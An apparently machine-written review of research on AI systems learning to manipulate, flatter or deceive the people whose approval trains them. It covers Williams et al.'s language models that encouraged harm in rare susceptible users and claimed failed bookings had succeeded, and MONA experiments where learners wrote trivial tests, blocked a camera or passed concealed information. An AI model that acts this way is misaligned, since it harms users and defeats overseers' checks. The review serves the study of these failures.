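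Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing people an article made them more interested in similar ones, and users who liked the top article came back more. The recommenders learned to predict clicks by supervised learning, without TD updates. Population-based training made them accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users also changed faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit their influence on users. Since the researchers wrote that influence into the simulation, the results are evidence about learning algorithms but not about how suggestible real readers are.

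Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets the benefit of its influence. With context swapping, Q-learning learned to defect in every run, and cooperation under population-based training fell close to its original level. In the news simulation, swapping made no noticeable difference to how much users changed. The researchers suspect that the copies diverged, so that a recommender suited to one audience kept being moved to a different one.

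### Whose judgement should count

Myopia can also encourage a system to influence people. Showing clickbait gains a recommender attention now but loses its users' trust later, so the recommender favours clickbait under a short horizon but not under a longer one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to argue that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people. A short horizon rules out plans that take many steps or a long time to pay off, but it also leaves delayed harm out of account.

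They extend the Markov decision process by adding the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates an action. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), and the learner's actions can change θ as well as s. In one of their examples, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this −100, but the exposure turns him into a believer who rates each further exposure +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

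Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with one possible, irreversible change in the person. If the changed person would give a higher average reward than the learner could ever get from the unchanged one, the change is always worthwhile for the learner over a long enough horizon. The flattered user fits this description, giving 0.9 per turn rather than 0.7.

The designer then has to decide which version of the person should judge. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers.

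| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back on everything | Ignores any objection she had before she changed |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her change for the better |
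| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves the course of her views unchanged | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, about the next step only | Permits clickbait and limits what the system can achieve |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer picks as correct | Somebody has to justify the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, each of which must do at least as well as without the system | Often permits only doing nothing |

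Judging outcomes by the person's initial reward function solves the flattery example. The unflattered user gives the flattering answer 0.6, and if she would still give later answers 0.7, flattery never increases the total reward, whatever the value of γ. But this objective can fail in other cases. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that maximises reward under his initial reward function would push him into poetry. He would come to dislike that life and give it −10 at every step, but the assistant would keep him there because the earlier Derek wanted it. The initial reward function doesn't stop the assistant from changing Derek, and it gives no weight to his later dislike of the life he ends up with.

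Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which guarantees that no version of the person does worse than if the system didn't exist, and picks a policy that can't be improved for one version without harming another. In Bob's case, the only policy that qualifies is to leave him alone. That seems right for conspiracy theories, but the same criterion would rule out a lesson that the pupil dislikes beforehand and values afterwards. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point by retelling Bob's example with the same numbers but an influence that sounds desirable. Because their examples already assume that the system knows every reward function exactly, more data about people's reactions wouldn't settle which version to obey.

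### Language models and susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would learn to exploit people's ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used a repeated form of Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which makes well-rated conversations more likely and badly rated ones less likely, without a critic or TD updates.

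The conversations lasted one or two turns and covered four situations:

- Users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, gave good ratings to a chatbot therapist that encouraged them.
- Users who asked for a booking gave bad ratings when the assistant admitted that the booking tool had failed, which they couldn't see for themselves.
- Users who were unsure about a harmful step enjoyed it in the short term if they took it, and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.
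- Users with strong political opinions gave good ratings to agreement.

Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged the harmful wishes, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the drawbacks of risky choices, and agreed with extreme opinions. The researchers found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Only the advice about risky choices closely resembles the flattery example, because the assistant's first message changes how the user rates later ones. The therapist and the political assistant told people what they already wanted to hear and got the good rating on the same turn, so a myopic learner has just as much incentive to do this as one that values future reward.

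The assumption that everyone rewards encouragement to take drugs is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from background information in the conversation, encouraged their harmful behaviour, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could still do this when the background no longer described those users as gullible.

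Such targeting increases reward and is hard to notice. Suppose 98 of 100 users give +1 to good advice and −1 to harmful encouragement, and the other two do the opposite. Average approval is 0.96 if the model gives everyone good advice, −0.96 if it gives everyone harmful encouragement, and 1 if it gives each group what that group approves of. Targeting therefore raises average approval by only 0.04 over good advice for everyone, and all of that gain comes from the two users whom the model harms.

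The first of the two main remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix standard safety data into the training. Even when this made up as much as 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Before this remedy, those scores had barely changed from the original model's, and when 2% of users were susceptible they did not differ at all. Tests built around ordinary prompts seldom contain the cues that set off the behaviour.

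The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This helped in several cases, but no version of the filter worked best in all of them. In the booking task, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings. The assistant instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often missed. For example, it questioned whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

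The experiments show that a model can learn to harm users who reward it for doing so, even if they are rare, as long as it can detect who they are. They can't show how many real people would reward harm, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users do so. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps. The results were unstable and not significantly more harmful than with one or two steps, which they attribute to a weak training method. Theory and toy problems therefore support the expectation that longer horizons make manipulation worse, but this experiment does not.

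### Approving of the action instead of the outcome

Paul Christiano, who later led the work on learning from comparisons, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action if she thought about it carefully, and takes the action with the highest estimate. *Abstract approval-direction* has the agent maximise the extent to which the operator would consider an action good "upon reflection". TAMER, a myopic learner, also picks the action with the highest predicted approval, but it predicts the approval a person gives with a quick key press.

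A far-sighted learner estimates how much approval the user will give from now on if it flatters her, while an approval-directed agent estimates what the overseer would think of the flattering answer itself. The later scores of 0.9 don't enter the agent's calculation, so it has no reason to produce them. If the overseer can see that honesty serves the user better in the long run, she can rate the present answer accordingly.

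Christiano accepted that this limits the agent. It takes an action only if the action looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so it can't use a good plan that she would never recognise as good. But he expected its failures to be mild. If the overseer rated actions carelessly, the agent would act carelessly, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might work hard to achieve it.

### MONA

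Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The policy chooses

π(s) = argmaxₐ [r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)]

Here r_I is the ordinary reward for the step, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. MONA uses this forecast instead of the γ·V(s′) that an ordinary far-sighted learner estimates from experience. If the learner stores action values, its error has the same form as TAMER's, with r_I + r_A in place of the human reward, so the learner doesn't bootstrap. The overseer may forecast as far ahead as she likes, but her approval must not depend on seeing what the action led to.

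Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary learner has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA learner's incentive covers only the state and rewards of the present step. The MONA learner could still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action, but not by influencing her to give higher rewards later.

They also prove that MONA can do more than copy the overseer. If r_A is the exact value of the next state under the best policy, MONA finds the best policy. If r_A is the value under some expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because it compares every action available now, assuming the expert's policy is followed afterward.

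The experiments concern multi-step reward hacking, where a learner gets a high return for undesired behaviour that requires a combination of at least two steps. In the coding experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, which earned a reward of up to 1 for passing those tests. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered, and this score counted a tenth as much as the program's.

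Suppose the model can write either thorough tests, 60% of which its program will pass, or trivial tests that any program will pass. If all the tests are correct, the total reward is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for the thorough set and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for the trivial set. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the second reward as well, so it favours trivial tests. Under MONA, both sets earn 0.1 at the first step, so training does not favour easier tests.

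In ten runs of each method, the ordinary learner wrote correct tests that all had the same answer, and scored well on them but badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA learner had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from how far back each learner carried them. The training used a policy-gradient method with a second model to estimate values, but Farquhar and colleagues withheld some details, so it isn't clear whether those estimates bootstrapped. They also told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected learning in subtle ways.

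The grid-world experiment, Camera Dropbox, allowed longer plans. The learner earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the learner first blocks the camera's view with one of the two boxes, it can push both into the hole. If the intended solution of pushing in one box took 10 steps and the trick took 30, their returns would be 0.9 and 1.7.

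Farquhar and colleagues used value iteration here instead of TD updates, and varied how many steps the learner looked ahead. With accurate approval, looking one step ahead produced the intended behaviour, while longer horizons led the learner to block the camera. When they added noise to the approval, the learner that looked one step ahead solved the task less reliably. Even with a lot of noise, the learner did the job well at an intermediate horizon without blocking the camera.

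In a third experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning taught a model to pass concealed information from one step to the next, while MONA did not.

### What the overseer has to foresee

Under MONA, the overseer looks ahead instead of the learner, so the overseer's foresight limits what the learner can learn. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which leading players took for a blunder but which turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who rated moves in advance would have discouraged it. In Go this would only make the learner play worse, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is as unreliable as human approval, a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit a fault in the reward, and an overseer can't always tell which. Farquhar and colleagues consider the loss in performance too great for present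 systems and recommend monitoring those more closely. They intend MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer check.

Showing the overseer what happened after an action helps her judge it, but also restores the learner's incentive to plan over a long horizon. Farquhar and colleagues tried calculating approval by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result. The learner soon learned to steer the frozen copy into reward hacking, much as an ordinary learner coordinates with its own future behaviour. They therefore rank sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. An overseer who predicts how useful an action will be is near the safe end. At the other end, the whole task is run and the observed reward is passed back as approval, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. CollabLLM's simulated conversations are closer to ordinary reinforcement learning,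 though their short window limits how far ahead an action's effects can add to its reward.

This conflicts with another remedy for flattery. People often rate sycophantic answers highly because they haven't yet seen the consequences. A 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues would show raters simulated consequences before they judge. Better-informed ratings could reduce flattery within a single answer, which MONA can't prevent. If a flattering answer received an immediate reward of 0.8 and an honest one 0.7, a MONA learner would flatter unless the overseer's forecast favoured the honest one by more than 0.1. But ratings based on consequences also reward any plan that makes the consequences look good. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep outcomes out of the ratings and improve judgements of single steps in other ways. That is reasonable if single steps are small enough to judge, but it helps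 little with users who readily approve of harmful advice on the first turn.

Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. A model may have learned to plan ahead before this training began, and a myopic learner can find a reward hack by chance if the first step happens to look good. Performance also doesn't always improve with a longer horizon. In one constructed example, a learner that looks one step ahead gets a return of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

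None of the experiments included a human rater whose standards the learner could change. The coding task had two steps, and models or fixed rules supplied all the feedback. The case for using MONA against flattery therefore rests on the proof about incentives and on an analogy between flattering a user and weakening a test or blocking a camera.

There is little follow-up evidence. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed the main grid-world result using the data released with the original work, then replaced the perfect overseer with several imperfect ones, including classifiers trained to predict approval. With the learned overseers, it found no reward hacking but a substantial loss of ability. The PPO runs lasted only 768 to 3,072 training steps and used horizons of one and four steps. The absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety, because a learner that struggles to push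 one box into the hole is unlikely to block the camera and push in two. A limited search found no replication of the language-model experiments.

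## How people learn from social approval

People also learn from approval. Psychologists and neuroscientists often describe this learning with the equations of reinforcement learning, treating a smile, a compliment or a like as the reward. Some of their evidence supports temporal-difference (TD) learning, but most studies of social approval fit a simpler rule that doesn't estimate future reward.

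### Dopamine and prediction errors

The simpler rule is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 to explain how animals learn that one event predicts another:

V ← V + α·(r − V)

The prediction error is r − V, where r is the reward received and V is the expected reward. It has the same form as the error in a TD update with γ = 0.

The best-known biological evidence for the full TD update comes from dopamine neurons in monkeys. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the firing of these neurons with the TD error in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997). *How social cognition can inform social decision making* summarises the classic recordings. As monkeys learned that a cue predicted juice, the neurons began to fire at the cue instead of the juice. If the expected juice didn't come, their firing dropped.

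Suppose the juice is worth 1 and γ = 1. The cue comes without warning, so the value just before it is about 0.

| Event | TD error | Rescorla-Wagner error |
|---|---|---|
| Juice, before learning | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Cue, after learning | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | none, because no outcome has arrived |
| Juice, after learning | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Juice fails to come | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

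The two rules differ only at the cue, so only the burst of firing there supports TD learning over the other rule.

Theoretical and experimental work cited by Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* suggests that dopamine may signal action prediction errors as well as reward. These errors measure the difference between what an animal does and what it usually does. Learning from them strengthens whatever the animal does often, whether or not anything good follows. The monkey recordings still match TD errors, but if dopamine carries both signals, a dopamine response to an action isn't enough to show that the action brought more reward than expected.

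### Learning who approves

The human reward system responds to verbal praise, approving faces and gains in reputation, according to research reviewed in *Prediction-error in the context of real social relationships modulates reward system activity*. In *Behavioral and Neural Properties of Social Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Rebecca Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn from such approval through prediction errors. Adults in a brain scanner interacted with three peers, who gave positive responses with different probabilities. Over the session, participants reacted faster to the faces of peers who responded positively more often, and rated those peers as more likeable.

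Jones and colleagues fitted a Rescorla-Wagner model to each person's sequence of responses. If a peer responds positively two times out of three, the expectation settles at around 0.67. With a learning rate (α) of 0.3, another positive response raises it to 0.77, while the absence of one lowers it to 0.47. Activity in the ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, two regions involved in processing reward, correlated with how people formed these expectations. Activity in part of the anterior cingulate cortex tracked changes in the expected value of each peer.

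Lockwood and Klein-Flügge (2020), in *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, call the difference between whether people expect to be liked and whether they are a social prediction error. In the studies they review, activity in the ventral striatum tracks both social and non-social prediction errors, which suggests that people learn from approval through a general learning mechanism. Some other regions may specialise in social errors. These studies use brain scans that measure blood oxygen, so they can't show that dopamine neurons produced the signal.

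These studies are good evidence that people learn about approval from prediction errors, but they don't show that people use TD learning. When a trial ends with the peer's response, there is no later state to value, so TD learning predicts the same error as a simpler rule that subtracts the current estimate from the reward. The difference between the rules can be easy to miss because some papers call the simpler one temporal-difference learning. *Modelling Spirals of Silence and Echo Chambers* does this for its rule for learning from social feedback, and Turner and colleagues use the term in the same way.

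A better test would use a sequence of signs. Suppose a friend's name on a phone screen reliably comes before a compliment, and a particular sound reliably comes before the name. TD learning predicts that the surprise will move back from the compliment to the name, and then to the sound. The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot pass value from one sign to an earlier one.

### Likes and the timing of posts

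Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, looked for reward learning outside the laboratory, in over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They treated each user like a rat that can press a lever whenever it wants, with likes in place of food. If likes act as rewards, people should post sooner when likes come in faster.

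Their model calculates this error after each post:

δ = R − C/τ − R̄·τ

R is the number of likes, τ is the time since the previous post, and C sets the effort of posting, which is greater when posts are close together. R̄ is a running estimate of net reward per unit of time, so R̄·τ is the reward a person would normally earn while waiting. The model uses δ to update R̄ and to adjust the next wait. For example, if the last wait was longer than the one before and δ was negative, the next wait gets shorter.

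The model used by Lindström and colleagues has no discount factor and no value for the next state, but it takes some account of the future because it penalises waiting. The version of TD learning that maximises average reward has the error r − R̄·τ + V(s′) − V(s). If posting always returns the user to the same state, the two values cancel, which leaves the error in Lindström and colleagues' model, apart from its effort term. Their model is therefore compatible with TD learning, but a good fit can't show that people pass value back from later states to earlier ones.

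The model described the timing of posts better than a constant average wait for about 70% of the Instagram users. Their waits were about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter when the estimated reward rate was high. On the forums, the difference ranged from 8% to 18%. But a constant wait is easy to improve on, because people's enthusiasm rises and falls for many reasons. Someone with a new garden may post more often and take pictures that others like more.

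An experiment dealt with this problem by controlling the likes. In a 25-minute session, 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted, believing that other participants would see them. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, with the order varied between people. The average wait between posts was 10.9% longer when likes were scarce, so likes affected behaviour.

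The effect is small compared with what the theory predicts for someone who cares only about likes. In the model, the net reward for each post is R − C/τ, so the net reward per unit of time is (R − C/τ)/τ, which is highest when τ = 2C/R. Tripling the likes should therefore cut the ideal wait between posts by two thirds. The experiment slightly more than tripled the average number of likes, from 4.5 to 14.5. People may have needed more time to notice the change or valued each additional like less, but they probably also had other reasons to post.

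### Reward learning and habit

Turner and colleagues tested whether habit is one of those reasons. They used 684,943 posts by 2,696 Twitter users, and registered their analysis in advance before repeating it on the larger part of the sample. Their best models combine two waiting times:

wait = ω·H + (1 − ω)·C/R̂

R̂ is the number of likes the person expects, and H is the person's habitual wait. Both follow one-step rules, so neither includes an estimate of later reward. The weight ω sets how much habit affects the wait. Suppose C = 10 and a person expects 5 likes and posts every two days. If the person comes to expect 10 likes, reward learning alone would shorten the wait to one day. With ω = 0.7, the wait falls only to 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 days.

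Models of this kind fitted better than models with only habit or only reward learning, and better than the model of Lindström and colleagues. Frequent posters tended to have a higher habit weight. Younger people and women relied slightly more on reward learning. The researchers found no relationship between the model's learning parameters and wellbeing.

They also checked for reward learning more directly. When a post got more likes than the average of the previous ten, the person tended to wait less time before the next post than they had before that one. The relationship was weak (standardised coefficient −0.031), but simulated users without reward learning didn't show it. However, the simulations assumed that likes don't depend on how long a person waits, which Turner and colleagues admit is unlikely. If posts after a long gap attract more likes, an unusually long wait would tend to precede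 both extra likes and a shorter wait, even if the person learned nothing. The meme experiment is therefore stronger evidence that likes cause people to post sooner.

### When the person who approves has gone

Children often keep doing what their parents have praised even when the parents are not there. Habit can explain why they repeat the same actions, but not how they find new ways to reach the same goal. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) propose that people learn to predict a caregiver's approval and then use that prediction as their own reward.

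One test of the idea used a simulated learner in a grid of 25 squares with three obstacles. Each step forward reduced the learner's reward by 0.045, and a simulated caregiver gave a reward of 0.4 when the learner reached a green square. The learner used PPO with a standard library's default λ of 0.95, so it made temporal-difference updates. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left, and the learner soon stopped going to the green square.

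This follows from the rewards. Ignoring discounting, walking to a goal three steps ahead gives a total reward of 0.4 − 3 × 0.045 = 0.265 while the caregiver is present. Once she has gone, the same walk gives −0.135, while turning on the spot carries no penalty.

A second version of the learner also trained an internal reward model on the caregiver's rewards. Its total reward was

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

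Rₑ is the penalty for moving, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the internal model's prediction of that reward. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is absent. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal model by supervised learning, without TD updates. Most steps brought no approval, so they balanced the training data to include enough of the rare rewards. After the caregiver left, the learner with this internal model reached the goal as often as one still receiving her rewards.

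The learner could also keep learning after the caregiver left. In another test, the caregiver rewarded it in grids with one obstacle and left before it faced grids with five. Training on its internal reward made it significantly better at the new grids than a copy whose policy stayed fixed. It did not perform significantly differently from a learner that still received the caregiver's real rewards, although ten runs may be too few to detect a modest difference. The internal model probably transfers well because it only has to rate reaching the green square as good, whereas the policy has to find a different route in each grid.

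The method failed when the internal model had too little training. With a twelfth of the data, the learner's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but it reached fewer goals. It had learned to move in loops, called positive circuits, that the faulty model rewarded, and the caregiver was no longer there to correct them.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also had the caregiver reward the learner for helping. A boulder blocked another character's path to the green square, and the learner earned approval when that character got there. With the internal model, the learner kept moving boulders out of the way after the caregiver left. But Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a real caregiver might praise the learner as soon as it moved the boulder. The learner would then come to value moving boulders, whether or not this helped anyone.

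These experiments show that internalised approval can keep behaviour going, but they included no human learners, so they don't show that people learn this way. The first learner's failure also depends on counting the caregiver's absence as zero reward. TAMER would have kept the behaviour, but it couldn't have improved in the harder grids without feedback.

### Byrnes's hypothesis of an innate approval reward

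Rong and Kleiman-Weiner assume that approval is rewarding. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests that this may be because the human brain has an innate "Approval Reward", which makes it pleasant to believe that a friend or an admired person feels good about you, and unpleasant to believe the opposite. He attributes it to a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but nobody has yet identified the groups of neurons the circuit would need.

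According to Byrnes, imagining approval also produces a weaker form of this reward. He thinks that people may do this thousands of times a day, often without noticing, and that it accounts for pride and much of their self-image. It would also help explain why people follow norms when nobody will find out. Knowing that a violation will stay secret doesn't immediately remove the discomfort, just as knowing that a spider is in a sealed box doesn't immediately remove the fear.

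Byrnes's hypothesis is that imagining approval is itself rewarding, which differs from saying that people have learned to value the thought of praise. Suppose that thought has a learned value of 0.5 because real praise has often followed it. If praise never follows again, a TD learner's errors are negative until the value reaches 0. If imagining praise also gives an actual reward of 0.1 each time, the value settles at 0.1 instead. The hypothesis therefore predicts that imagined approval can keep motivating people without real approval. Byrnes supports the hypothesis with everyday observations and an argument about how the brain is organised, but no experiment has directly tested this prediction.

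One commenter on the proposal objected that approval reward could explain why people follow norms but not why they began to enforce them. Punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already see it as a sign that the punisher values honesty. If nobody had ever punished liars, nobody would expect approval for it, so approval could sustain the practice but could not have started it.

Byrnes replied that people first get angry for reasons unrelated to approval. For example, if one sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi, each makes the other's evening worse and may begin to treat her as an enemy. Everyone then learns that anger at a person usually means disliking what that person does. After that, someone who admires an honest friend can win the friend's approval by getting angry at a liar.

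The reply plausibly explains how enforcement begins, but much of the objection still holds because the first step depends on a separate tendency to treat people as friends or enemies. Byrnes said he hadn't worked out that mechanism in detail. The commenter found the account plausible, provided that Byrnes explains how the brain reclassifies people as friends or enemies.
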